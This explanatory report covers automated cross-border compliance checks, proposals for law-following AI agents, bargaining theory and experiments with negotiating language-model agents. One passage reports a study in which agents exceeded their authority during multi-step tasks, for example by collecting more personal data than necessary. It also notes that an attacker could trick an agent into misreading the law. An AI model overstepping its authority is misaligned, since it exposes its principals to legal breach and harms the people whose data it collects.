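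Suppose a bank in Singapore is about to send a loan to a company in Malaysia. The bank enters the two jurisdictions, the type of transaction and the amount. Its rules engine finds the matching rules, requests any it lacks from the Malaysian bank's node or a regulator's node, and produces a checklist. The proof engine works through the checklist and files the proofs under a single reference number, which is sent with the payment. The receiving bank can then verify the proofs without repeating every check.

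One rule on this checklist requires a Malaysian company to get approval from Malaysia's central bank before its foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated lenders abroad exceeds a total of 100 million ringgit. Malaysian banks usually ask the borrower to declare what it owes and, where necessary, to produce the approval letter. If a required letter is missing, the bank sends the money back. In Mandala, the central bank's node checks the loan records and any approval before the lender pays.

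The second test case was a South Korean company buying unlisted debt securities from an Australian one. Suppose the securities cost $120,000 and the buyer sets off $30,000 that the seller already owes it, so only $90,000 crosses the border. A check on that transfer alone would miss the reporting requirement, because Korea's $100,000 threshold applies to the full value of the securities. The set-off has its own threshold of $5,000. A program can easily check rules like these, which are tedious for a bank clerk, because each compares a number with a limit.

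The project chose its rules for that quality. Its templates take numbers and categories, such as a loan amount or a name on a sanctions list, and return a yes, a no or a notification. BIS mentions qualitative rules only as a possible later addition. Mandala could therefore check the institute's €400,000 payment, but it cannot decide whether B protects patients adequately.

The trial was also small. BIS attached the proofs to messages between two test banks in an experimental environment run by Swift, the main network for bank payment messages, and to a prototype digital currency on a test network. This shows that the parts can work together, but not that the system would be cheaper or faster in a real bank. BIS says the possible savings need more analysis.

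Each bank that uses the shared software remains responsible for interpreting the official rules and keeping its own node up to date. But the software also raises the question of who is liable if the Malaysian node supplies an outdated rule and the Singaporean bank relies on it. The project left this question for later. The same question would arise if two negotiating agents exchanged their rules.

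A second phase began in November 2025. According to BIS's *Project Mandala* page, the central banks of India, Kuwait and the Philippines have joined those of Australia, Malaysia and Singapore. The Bank of France, which contributed to the first phase, is now a full partner, and the Bank of Korea is no longer listed. The new phase is meant to measure the benefits empirically and to cover more kinds of transaction. The November announcement included no results.

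### Proving compliance without showing the data

A bank can't simply send its client files abroad to show that it has checked them. For checks against public sanctions lists, Mandala uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls differ in colour without revealing which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

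In Mandala, the statement is roughly "I ran this program on my client's details and this sanctions list, and it found no match." The sending bank's computer records every step of the run, encoded so that any false step affects much of the record. It then publishes hashes of the record, the same kind of fingerprint that protects the agent's tokens, so that the record can't be changed unnoticed. A formula that the sending bank can't control picks a few places in the record for inspection, and random numbers mask the client's details there. The receiving bank checks that those places are consistent with each other, and a false record would almost certainly fail this check. The proof also includes a hash of the sanctions list, so the receiving bank can tell whether the sender used the current version.

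The banks need a different method when both have secrets, for example when the receiving bank keeps a private blacklist. They use *multi-party computation*, in which their computers jointly process encrypted inputs and the banks learn only the answer.

The institute may want assurance that all 40,000 patients agreed to research use. The agency could use a zero-knowledge proof in the licence to show that its database holds a consent record for each scan, without revealing any names. The proof would show only that the program checking the records ran correctly on the database. The institute would still need an auditor to check that the records are genuine and a lawyer to check that the program states A's consent law correctly.

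### Agents that interpret the law themselves

Because so much law resists encoding, some researchers want agents to read it directly. They use the name *Law-Following AI* for agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, and they propose to make such behaviour a legal requirement in some settings. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, make the case for this. An agent that only does what its principal wants will also serve a bad one. One could give the agent moral principles that its principal can't override, but people disagree about which ones. Law has known sources, courts that settle disputes about it and, in a democracy, a better claim to legitimacy.

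The case for building refusals into an AI agent is strongest for public bodies like the agency. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and the threat of prison or a ruined career doesn't deter an AI agent. Such a refusal would prevent some harms that a court could only address afterwards.

The workshop also discussed drawbacks. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and an agent that applied every rule to the letter might enforce some more harshly than the legislature intended. Designers would have to choose whether the agent follows a law's text or its purpose. The agent must also reason reliably about law, because it would save little time if it consulted a lawyer on every legal question.

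A cross-border agent must also know whose law to follow. *Treaty-Following AI* avoids this problem by proposing that the agent follow its principal's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty that both states have accepted. The proposal covers agents deployed by states and largely leaves aside AI used to negotiate treaties, so it would constrain an agent carrying out a deal more directly than one drafting it.

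Its central step is a "treaty-interpreting chain-of-thought loop". A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Before acting, the agent would spend computing time looking for treaty problems and deciding whether its goal or next action was lawful. Suppose A and B have a treaty that allows the use of patient data "for care and research" only, and someone tells the agency's agent to accept the institute's draft. The agent would find the treaty article, notice that the draft's promise to "comply with lawful requests from public authorities" could allow other uses, interpret the article, and refuse to accept the draft.

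The proposal describes two options for interpreting the treaty. The agent could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or states could write special rules into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes. The second option would be harder to negotiate, but an agent that was unsure what the treaty meant could refer the question to that body.

### Should a model police itself?

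In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object that the loop uses a language model, which only predicts likely text and so doesn't weigh legal risk as a judge does. They also argue that safeguards shouldn't depend on a model's reasoning. Access permissions determine whether an agent can send a file, and software can enforce them every time. The loop instead relies on the model to write a refusal, which it might not do. They call this "merely advanced prompt engineering".

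The first objection is weak because researchers can test whether a model's answers are right, regardless of how it produces them. O'Keefe and colleagues treat legal reasoning as a capability to evaluate, although they warn that benchmarks can be unrepresentative or leak into training data.

Their second objection is much stronger. If an attacker tricks the agent into misreading the draft licence, the same trick may corrupt its reading of the treaty, so the safeguard could fail when the agency needs it. Agents also overstep their authority without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether 13 models stayed within their authority during tasks with many steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% of runs included conduct that the researchers mapped to the EU's rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. Among the runs in which models overstepped and a legal provision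 applied, 93.5% involved provisions from at least two jurisdictions. A single unauthorized act by its agent could therefore put the agency in breach of both A's and B's law.

But access permissions aren't enough either. They can stop the agent from opening the scan archive, but they can't determine whether B's protection is adequate. Work on payments offers a partial reply to Osmond and Jego. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) leave enforcement to ordinary software, as South and colleagues do for mandates. The model only suggests a payment, and fixed rules written by people determine whether it goes ahead.

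The agency could combine the two approaches. Its agent would read B's law and report possible problems, while separate software enforced the mandate's signing conditions. If the agent misread the law, it could waste the director's time or fail to warn her, but it could not sign the licence unless those conditions were met.

### How reliably models apply the law of several places

The most direct measurement is *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test that applies the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Chinese law may make the contract depend on a guardian's approval, Californian law may let the teenager cancel it, and German law may require a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

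When the question named a single jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% of the time. In the hardest task, the models had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its conclusion from a pool of candidates. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 86.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but mix up which legal system each belongs to. This seems to be only part of the explanation. In the matching task, GPT-5.6 was right about each jurisdiction 47–51% of the time, hardly more often than it was right about all three, so it tended to get all three right or all three wrong. If it had been confusing two legal systems, it should often have got the third right. The form of the question may have caused many of the failures.

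The high scores also call for caution. The researchers kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5, agreed on the answer, which removed many questions that are difficult for models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Citations were poor throughout. On a scale where 100 means citing exactly the right sources, GPT-5.6 scored 60 on questions about one jurisdiction and 19 on the matching task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and 52. Citation accuracy matters more to the agency than the multiple-choice results, because its lawyer can check a conclusion quickly only if the agent cites the right provision.

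Models also struggle to tell which version of a law applies. Bae cites two tests. In one, a standard search-and-answer system never retrieved the correct version of a French tax provision. In the other, nine models strongly favoured the newer law when deciding Chinese civil cases from around the time of a major reform. Some of the rules that the drafters of a seven-year licence relied on are likely to change before it expires.

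The evidence is more encouraging for open-textured standards such as reasonableness. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which models judged whether someone had acted reasonably much as human jurors did, including giving more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it cost. A model might therefore predict quite well whether A's regulator would find B's protection adequate. But a predicted approval has no legal force, and the agency would still be in breach if the regulator disagreed.

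The agency should therefore let its agent block a term based on its own reading of an open-textured rule, but never approve one on that basis. If the agent finds that B's protection may be inadequate, it can send the director the draft clause, the provision of B's law that raised the problem and the date of the version it read. Her lawyer then has one statute to check, and the agent can keep negotiating the fee.

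## How two agents find terms both sides can accept

While the director's lawyer studies B's law on the security service, the two agents can bargain over the other terms. They have to find out whether any deal suits both sides and, if several do, choose one. Economists developed most of the theory of bargaining with people in mind. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, argue that the theory fits software better than it fits people, because a program follows rules fixed before the talks begin. That is truer of hand-written programs than of language models, whose behaviour researchers have to measure.

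### What each package is worth

Suppose the institute now wants the agency's whole archive for its study instead of 40,000 scans. The director issues a new mandate that includes figures in euros, offers a choice of two or ten years' retention, and keeps the other limits unchanged. If the institute keeps the scans for two years and processes them in A, the licence is worth €5 million to the institute and costs the agency €2 million, including staff time and the risk of a leak. Keeping the scans for ten years adds €4 million to the institute's value and €1 million to the agency's cost. Processing them in B instead of A adds €2 million to the value and €3 million to the cost.

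| Package | Value to the institute | Cost to the agency | Surplus | Fees both could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, processed in A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 10 years, processed in A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| 2 years, processed in B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 to 7 |
| 10 years, processed in B | 11 | 6 | 5 | 6 to 11 |

The agency's reservation value for a package is its cost, because at any lower fee it would rather keep the scans to itself. The institute's reservation value is what the package is worth to it. If *c* is the cost, *v* the value and *f* the fee, the agency gains *f* − *c* and the institute gains *v* − *f*. A fee is acceptable to both when

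*c* ≤ *f* ≤ *v*

The zone of possible agreement contains every lawful package paired with any fee that meets this condition. At either end of the fee range, one side gains nothing, so it has no particular reason to sign. The surplus is the sum of the two gains, *v* − *c*. The fee doesn't change the surplus, because it only moves money between the two sides.

A's storage rule excludes both packages processed in B, but the parties lose nothing by it here. Moving the processing to B would lose the agency 3 and gain the institute only 2, so they would do better to leave it in A even if the law gave them the choice. If processing in B were worth 5 to the institute, the ten-year package there would have a surplus of 8, and the parties would lose 2 because of the rule. An agent could usefully report this loss to the director, who could take it to the legislature, but the agent still would not be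 allowed to offer the package.

A party's reservation value also depends on its alternatives. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, defines the reservation level as the payoff from a party's best outside option. If a hospital group elsewhere offered the institute a licence that left it 2 better off, the institute would pay the agency at most 7 for the ten-year package, and the range of possible fees would narrow to between 3 and 7.

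### Why the agents should discuss the terms together

Suppose the agents have provisionally agreed on two years in A for a fee of 3.5, so that each side gains 1.5. With ten years in A for a fee of 6, each would gain 3. A deal is *Pareto efficient* if no other available deal is better for one party without being worse for the other, so the two-year deal is not Pareto efficient.

The improvement comes from a package trade. The agency accepts eight more years, which cost it 1 but are worth 4 to the institute, and the institute pays 2.5 more in return. This doubles the surplus from 3 to 6.

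The agents could easily miss this trade by settling one issue at a time. If they fix the fee at 3.5 and then turn to retention, the agency's agent should refuse any extra years, because they would raise the agency's costs and the fee is no longer open. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) compared bargaining over all issues as a package, separately but at the same time, and one after another. In their model, the package procedure was the best for each party and the only one that always produced Pareto-efficient deals, whether or not the agents knew each other's preferences.

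Packages are harder to compute. The licence has only four possible packages, but ten issues with five options each would make nearly ten million. The table also assumes that the effects of retention and location can be added together. If ten years of storage in B worried the agency more than the sum of the two changes, someone would have to estimate the effect of that package directly.

Pareto efficiency does not determine the fee. Ten years in A is efficient at a fee of 3.1, which gives the institute nearly all the gain, and also at a fee of 8.9.

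### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known answer to the question of the fee comes from the mathematician John Nash. He asked what two rational bargainers would agree on if they were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences completely. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), he set conditions that any reasonable answer should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
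- If the parties' positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged.
- The units in which each party's preferences are measured make no difference.

Under the condition about removing options, A's storage rule should not affect the fee for the package in A, because the rule removes the packages in B, which the parties would not have chosen.

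Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one. For ten years in A, the product is (*f* − 3) × (9 − *f*). A fee of 5 gives 2 × 4 = 8, a fee of 8 gives 5 × 1 = 5, and a fee of 6 gives the maximum, 3 × 3 = 9. When money is worth the same to both sides, the solution is always the package with the largest surplus, with the fee at the midpoint of its range. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the condition about better deals can be replaced by a requirement that both parties gain.

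The solution depends on outside options. If the institute had the rival offer worth 2, the midpoint of the range from 3 to 7 would be 5, so the institute would save €1 million without taking up that offer.

It also works without money, which matters because a jurisdiction might forbid its hospitals to charge for patient data. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, because he has no better way to compensate Jack. With money, he would keep the ball and pay Jack instead, and each would gain 9. An agency that couldn't charge a fee might end up asking for things it doesn't much want, such as early access to the institute's results.

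The equal split follows from Nash's conditions, but a party may reject it as unfair, for instance because the patients get no share, and this disagreement can be a value conflict. The conditions also don't show how two agents that know only their own figures could reach a fee of 6.

### Taking turns

Most negotiating programs exchange offers in turn. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), this *alternating-offers protocol* is standard for two parties, and an extended version serves for three or more. At each turn an agent can accept the last offer, make a counteroffer or quit. The talks on the archive might go like this:

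1. The agency's agent offers two years in A for 4.5.
2. The institute's agent asks for ten years in A for 4.
3. The agency's agent agrees to ten years but asks for 8.
4. The institute's agent offers 5.5.
5. The agency's agent asks for 6.
6. The institute's agent accepts.

The acceptance covers only these terms. The agency's agent still can't sign until the director has decided about the security service.

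A protocol can influence the fee as much as the parties' valuations do. Suppose that both agents know every figure, that the agency's agent moves first, and that each round of delay destroys a tenth of the surplus. With a deadline of one round, the agency's agent can demand a fee of 9, since the institute's only alternative is no deal. (This assumes that the institute accepts when it gains nothing. In practice the demand would have to be slightly lower.)

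With two rounds, the advantage moves to the institute. If the talks reached the second round, the surplus would have shrunk to 5.4 and the institute's agent could claim all of it. The agency's agent must therefore leave it 5.4 of the surplus in the first round, which means a fee of only 3.6. With three rounds, the same backward reasoning gives a fee of about 8.5. Each added round changes the fee by less, and with a hundred rounds the fee is about 6.2, close to the Nash solution.

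Fatima and colleagues derive the general formula behind these figures. The agency should check who makes the last offer before agreeing to a short deadline, because the choice between two rounds and three is worth almost €5 million here.

Real agents don't know all the figures, so the protocol guarantees much less. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, complains that researchers have produced hundreds of strategies for alternating offers but hardly any guarantees about how well they perform. The protocol also rewards stalling, since an agent that wastes time may get more concessions. In some evaluations, more than 75% of offers were repeats.

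One of the alternatives Mohammad describes discourages stalling. Once an agent repeats an offer, it must keep repeating it for the rest of the talks, and the agents can reach a deal only if both have proposed and accepted the same terms. In another approach, a mediator proposes a draft and revises it according to the parties' responses. Both A and B must trust the mediator.

### A rule for who gives way

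The protocol determines which moves an agent may make, but each agent still needs a strategy for choosing among them. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the side less willing to risk a breakdown should concede next.

Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, explains how this works between programs. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. An agent can either improve its last proposal for the other side or stand firm, and the talks fail if both stand firm in the same round. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

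*Z* = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from own proposal

Suppose the agents have settled on ten years in A, and the agency's agent proposes a fee of 8.5 while the institute's proposes 4. The agency would gain 5.5 from its own proposal and 1 from the institute's, so its *Z* is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%. The institute would gain 5 from its own proposal and 0.5 from the agency's, so its *Z* is 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. The agency has the lower *Z*, so it should concede just enough to make it the institute's turn to concede. If fees move in steps of €100,000, the talks begin as follows.

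| Agency asks | Institute offers | Agency's *Z* | Institute's *Z* | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 4.0 | 82% | 90% | Agency |
| 7.9 | 4.0 | 80% | 78% | Institute |
| 7.9 | 4.2 | 76% | 77% | Agency |
| 7.7 | 4.2 | 74% | 73% | Institute |

The proposals continue to approach each other until they meet at 6.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that each percentage is the chance of failure at which an agent does equally well by insisting on its own proposal or accepting the other's. If the agency's agent insists on 8.5, it gains 5.5 when the institute gives in and nothing when the talks fail. If it accepts 4, it gains 1 for certain, so insisting is better only while the chance of failure is below 82%. Harsanyi also showed that Zeuthen's rule leads to the same settlement as Nash's theory, as Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. The agent with the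 lower *Z* always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains, so every concession raises the product until it reaches its maximum.

The rule can fail at the last step. If both agents have the same *Z* just before they would reach agreement, both are supposed to concede. Either could do better by standing firm while the other concedes, but if both stand firm, they lose the deal.

A larger difficulty is that each agent needs to know the other's gains to calculate both values of *Z*. If the agents had those figures, they could skip the haggling. Endriss describes a much simpler protocol in which each agent makes one proposal and the proposal with the larger product of gains wins. Both agents would then do best to propose a deal with the largest possible product, which for the archive means ten years in A for 6.

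### Estimating what the other side wants

The agency's agent has to infer the institute's preferences from how the institute bargains. If the institute asks for ten years of retention in every counteroffer while the proposed fee rises from 3.5 million to 4 million and then 4.5 million, retention probably matters more to the institute than an extra million.

The agent can check this by making two offers that are equally good for the agency. Two years in A for 5 and ten years in A for 6 would each give the agency a gain of 3. The institute would gain nothing from the two-year offer and 3 from the ten-year one, so it should choose ten years. That choice would show that the extra eight years are worth more than 1 to the institute, without either side having to name its limit.

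*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes an existing strategy, Nice Tit-for-Tat, that turns such estimates into offers. The agent builds a model of the other side's preferences and uses it to estimate the Nash solution. It then measures how far the other side has moved towards that point and makes a matching concession. When several offers are equally good for its own side, it picks the one that is best for the other side according to the model. This makes acceptance more likely without making the offer worse for the agency.

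Conversation provides more evidence. From a remark such as "our reviewers always want to re-run the analysis years later", the agency's agent can learn something about retention that it couldn't learn from a number alone. Singh built a system that combines the parties' stated values with their dialogue to recommend a deal. The system always recommends one, even when no real package meets both sides' limits, because it works with a continuous range of gains and then looks for the nearest real package. Singh acknowledges that this last step can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. The effect was negligible in tests, but those tests assumed that the parties' outside options were worth nothing. Always recommending a deal would be a drawback for a public agency, because the correct recommendation would be to stop if the agency would lose more from every package than the institute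 would gain.

### Why the agents can't simply tell the truth

All this inference would be unnecessary if the agents exchanged their true reservation values and split the difference. For ten years in A, the agency's agent would report 3 and the institute's 9, giving a fee of 6. But if the institute's agent reports 7 instead, the fee falls to 5 and the institute gains €1 million. If the agency's agent reports 5 instead of 3, the fee rises to 7. If both exaggerate this way, the fee is 6 again. But if the agency's agent reports 7 and the institute's reports 5, their ranges appear not to overlap, and the parties lose a deal worth €6 million.

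Zlotkin and Rosenschein analysed this problem for agents that share out work instead of paying each other. Each agent declares how much its goal is worth to it, and an agent that declares less has to do less of the work. They compared two procedures for cases where both agents declare that their goals aren't worth pursuing alone. A "strict" procedure ends the talks, which discourages low declarations but also prevents good deals between truthful agents. A "tolerant" procedure lets the talks continue and preserves those deals, but an agent may then gain by understating its goal's worth even further. Neither procedure gives the agents a reason to declare their true figures.

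An agent can also lie about what it wants. In one of their examples, two agents have conflicting plans for rearranging stacks of blocks. One pretends that it would be equally satisfied by a different arrangement, which would be awkward for both agents to accommodate. The agents then settle on terms that raise the liar's expected gain from 2 to about 2.6. In the talks over the archive, the institute's agent could insist on processing in B, then drop the demand with a show of reluctance and ask for a lower fee in return. The agency's agent is fairly safe from this trick. Its mandate rules out processing in B, so it could never have met the demand and should concede nothing when the demand is dropped.

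### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better-designed procedure might seem able to make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in general without giving something up. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single item that can't be divided.
- Each knows its own valuation but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two valuations are independent.
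- Every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.
- Both parties care only about their expected gain in money and goods, and not about risk.
- Either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that a sale happens if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and some worthwhile deals will fail.

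The proof covers every possible negotiating procedure by replacing it with a confidential broker, who asks each party for its valuation, works out how that party would have bargained, and imposes the outcome. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, its way of bargaining was not its best one to begin with, so the proof only needs to consider brokers to whom the parties have no reason to lie. Such a broker must leave a buyer with a high valuation at least as much as the buyer could get by claiming a lower one, and the same applies to a seller who could claim a higher valuation. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, these amounts would on average add up to more than the surplus from trade.

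A numerical example illustrates the loss. Suppose each side thinks the other's figure for ten years in A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Both agents submit a price at the same moment, and if the institute's price is at least as high as the agency's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller, here the agency, asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 3, and the buyer, here the institute, offers two-thirds of its value plus 1.

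With the true figures of 3 and 9, the agency asks for 5, the institute offers 7, and the fee is 6. Both sides have shaded their figures but still reach a deal. If the licence were worth only 5 to the institute, however, the institute would offer about 4.3. That is below the agency's request for 5, so the talks would fail even though a deal would have created a surplus of 2. In this equilibrium the parties trade only when the surplus is at least 3, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure achieves a larger average gain.

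That rule blocks about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. An outsider could make the blocked deals possible only by paying a subsidy of at least €2 million per negotiation, which equals the average gain per negotiation when every worthwhile deal goes through.

The theorem's assumptions don't always hold. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile deal and gives nobody a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when the parties are risk-averse enough, or when their wealth has a large enough effect on how they value the item. An earlier version of the paper cites many results in which the inefficiency fades as the number of buyers and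 sellers grows.

Competition among even a few bidders would help the agency. If five institutes wanted an exclusive licence, the agency could hold a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder would then gain nothing by understating what the licence is worth to it, because its own bid doesn't set the price it pays.

Other features of the licence make honest bargaining harder. The agency knows how many of its scans are blurred or mislabelled, so part of the institute's valuation depends on information that only the agency has. The parties also have more than one figure to hide. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the problem to two assets, and even then each side's private information has three dimensions.

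Shading mostly affects the fee when the surplus is as large as 6, but it can easily prevent an agreement when the surplus is 1 or 2. When the last offers are close together, the agency's agent should therefore report the gap to the director instead of telling her that no deal exists.

### Checking for overlap in secret

The agents could avoid fruitless talks by first learning whether their limits overlap, without disclosing those limits. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. The solutions are a form of multi-party computation, which Project Mandala's banks use to check private blacklists.

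A simple version for the ten-year package in A works like this:

1. The agents agree on a list of possible fees, from 1 to 12.
2. The agency's computer marks each fee "yes" if the agency would accept it and "no" if it wouldn't. It marks 1 and 2 "no" and the rest "yes".
3. It encrypts each mark with a different key and sends the encrypted list to the institute.
4. The institute's computer obtains exactly one key, using a technique called *oblivious transfer*, which prevents the agency from learning which key it took. It chooses the key for 9, its maximum, and finds a "yes".
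5. It tells the agency's agent that the limits overlap.

The institute has learned that the agency would accept 9, but not that it would accept 3. The agency has learned only that the institute would pay at least 3. More complex protocols also detect when a computer doesn't follow the steps.

Trusted hardware can do the same job. Some processors have a sealed area, or *enclave*, whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running there. Each agent checks that this is the program they agreed on, then sends it an encrypted limit. The program compares the two limits, returns "overlap" or "no overlap", and deletes the limits. This is usually much faster than cryptography, so it suits complicated preferences over many packages. However, both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly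 found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. A government may also be reluctant to rely on a chip designed in the other party's jurisdiction.

Both methods can reveal the limits if the agents use them carelessly. If the institute's agent is allowed to repeat the test with different fees, it can find the agency's minimum in about four attempts. The agents should therefore commit to one figure each and run the test once per package. They should also be careful about what else the program reveals. If it returned the midpoint of the overlap as a suggested fee, the institute could work out the agency's minimum of 3 from the suggested 6 and its own maximum of 9.

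A yes or no doesn't identify the best package either, because all four packages in the table have some overlap, including two years in B, which has the smallest surplus. A program could compare the surpluses and report only the best lawful package, leaving the agents to bargain over the fee.

Confidentiality does not make the agents honest. The broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof keeps every report confidential, so their theorem also applies to a perfectly secure computer. Confidentiality prevents a truthful agent's figure from being used against it later, but an agent can still gain by submitting a false figure when that figure affects the fee. Even in a simple overlap test, the institute's agent could enter 7 instead of 9. It would learn from a "yes" that the agency will accept 7, but a "no" might end talks that should have succeeded. The program also can't detect that the director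 has underestimated the cost of a leak.

### When the agents follow different rules

Two agents can also miss a good deal because their procedures don't fit together. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. Suppose the agency's agent opens at 9.5 and is programmed to drop to 6 after the third refusal. The institute's agent refuses twice and leaves, so they miss a deal in which each side would have gained €3 million. Neither program has malfunctioned, but anyone who reads only one side's log would think the other side was unreasonable.

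An agent used to alternating offers may repeat a proposal as a harmless way to delay, but if the other agent is following the protocol Endriss describes, a round in which both stand firm ends the talks. One agent may take "accepted" to cover only the retention period, while the other takes it to cover the whole package. Differences in working hours and public holidays could also make a delay in B look like a refusal in A.

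People usually notice such a misunderstanding and ask about it, but software may miss it and repeat the same failure across thousands of negotiations before anyone looks. The agents should therefore exchange a short statement of procedure before the first offer. It should cover the permitted moves, the deadline, who makes the last offer, whether acceptance applies to one term or the whole package, and how long an agent may stay silent before that counts as a refusal. It should also require an agent to give notice before quitting and allow the other side one final offer. In the example, that rule alone would have let the agency's agent propose 6.

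## How AI agents have negotiated in experiments

Bargaining theory mostly describes agents that calculate correctly and stick to their strategy. Language models don't always do either, so researchers have tested them in many thousands of negotiations with each other and sometimes with people. The experiments cover business-school cases, sales of household goods, a board game and a simulated trade war between six countries.

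The newest models in these experiments came out in late 2025 or early 2026, and two of the main studies used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current agents are probably better at many of the tasks.

Most of the evidence also comes from consumer haggling and similar one-off deals, in which two agents exchange a few messages. States deal with the same counterparts for decades, often over terms that a legislature must approve, so the size of a price advantage in a used-goods sale is a poor guide to the advantage an agent might gain in a treaty negotiation. Errors such as exceeding a limit or losing track of an agreed figure are more likely to carry over to treaty negotiations, because they come from how a model handles instructions and long conversations.

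### How much of the available value agents find

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. Each agent knew its own payoffs and outside option but not the other side's, and the two exchanged messages for up to six rounds. One case was a job offer with several terms, so the agents could trade concessions on one term for gains on another. The researchers compared the surplus each pair created to the largest possible.

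Pairs of business students reached 87% on average. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. In the talks over A's hospital archive, where the best lawful package has a surplus of €6 million, an 80% result would waste €1.2 million. Neither side would be likely to notice, because each knows only its own figures.

The weaker models improved when the researchers added a *scaffold*, software that makes a model record what it has learned about the other side and plan each round before writing a message. With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90%, and no model did significantly worse than the students. The strongest models gained little. A government without access to the newest model could therefore close part of the gap by building better software around an older one.

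However, the scaffold gave the models more to keep track of. In cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy fell from 80% to 57%, so ordinary software should do the calculations.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with students who had just taken a negotiation course. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus as the buyer. When it used the scaffold to negotiate a job offer, it took 46%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The students had received coaching in package trades just before the job-offer test, which may have helped them.

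### Warmth, dominance and impasse

The largest experiment is the MIT competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Its 278 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came mainly from the instructions. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated three cases, which were a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Every agent met every other in both roles of each case, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

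The researchers used another model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy). They also compared agents by dominance, or forcefulness. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often, and they earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more.

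These results are compatible because an agent that fails to reach a deal scores poorly. In the rental and job cases, it received 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and averages 1,800 points per deal, while a dominant agent reaches a deal in 70% and averages 2,000. Including the negotiations that fail, the warm agent averages 1,670 points and the dominant one 1,550.

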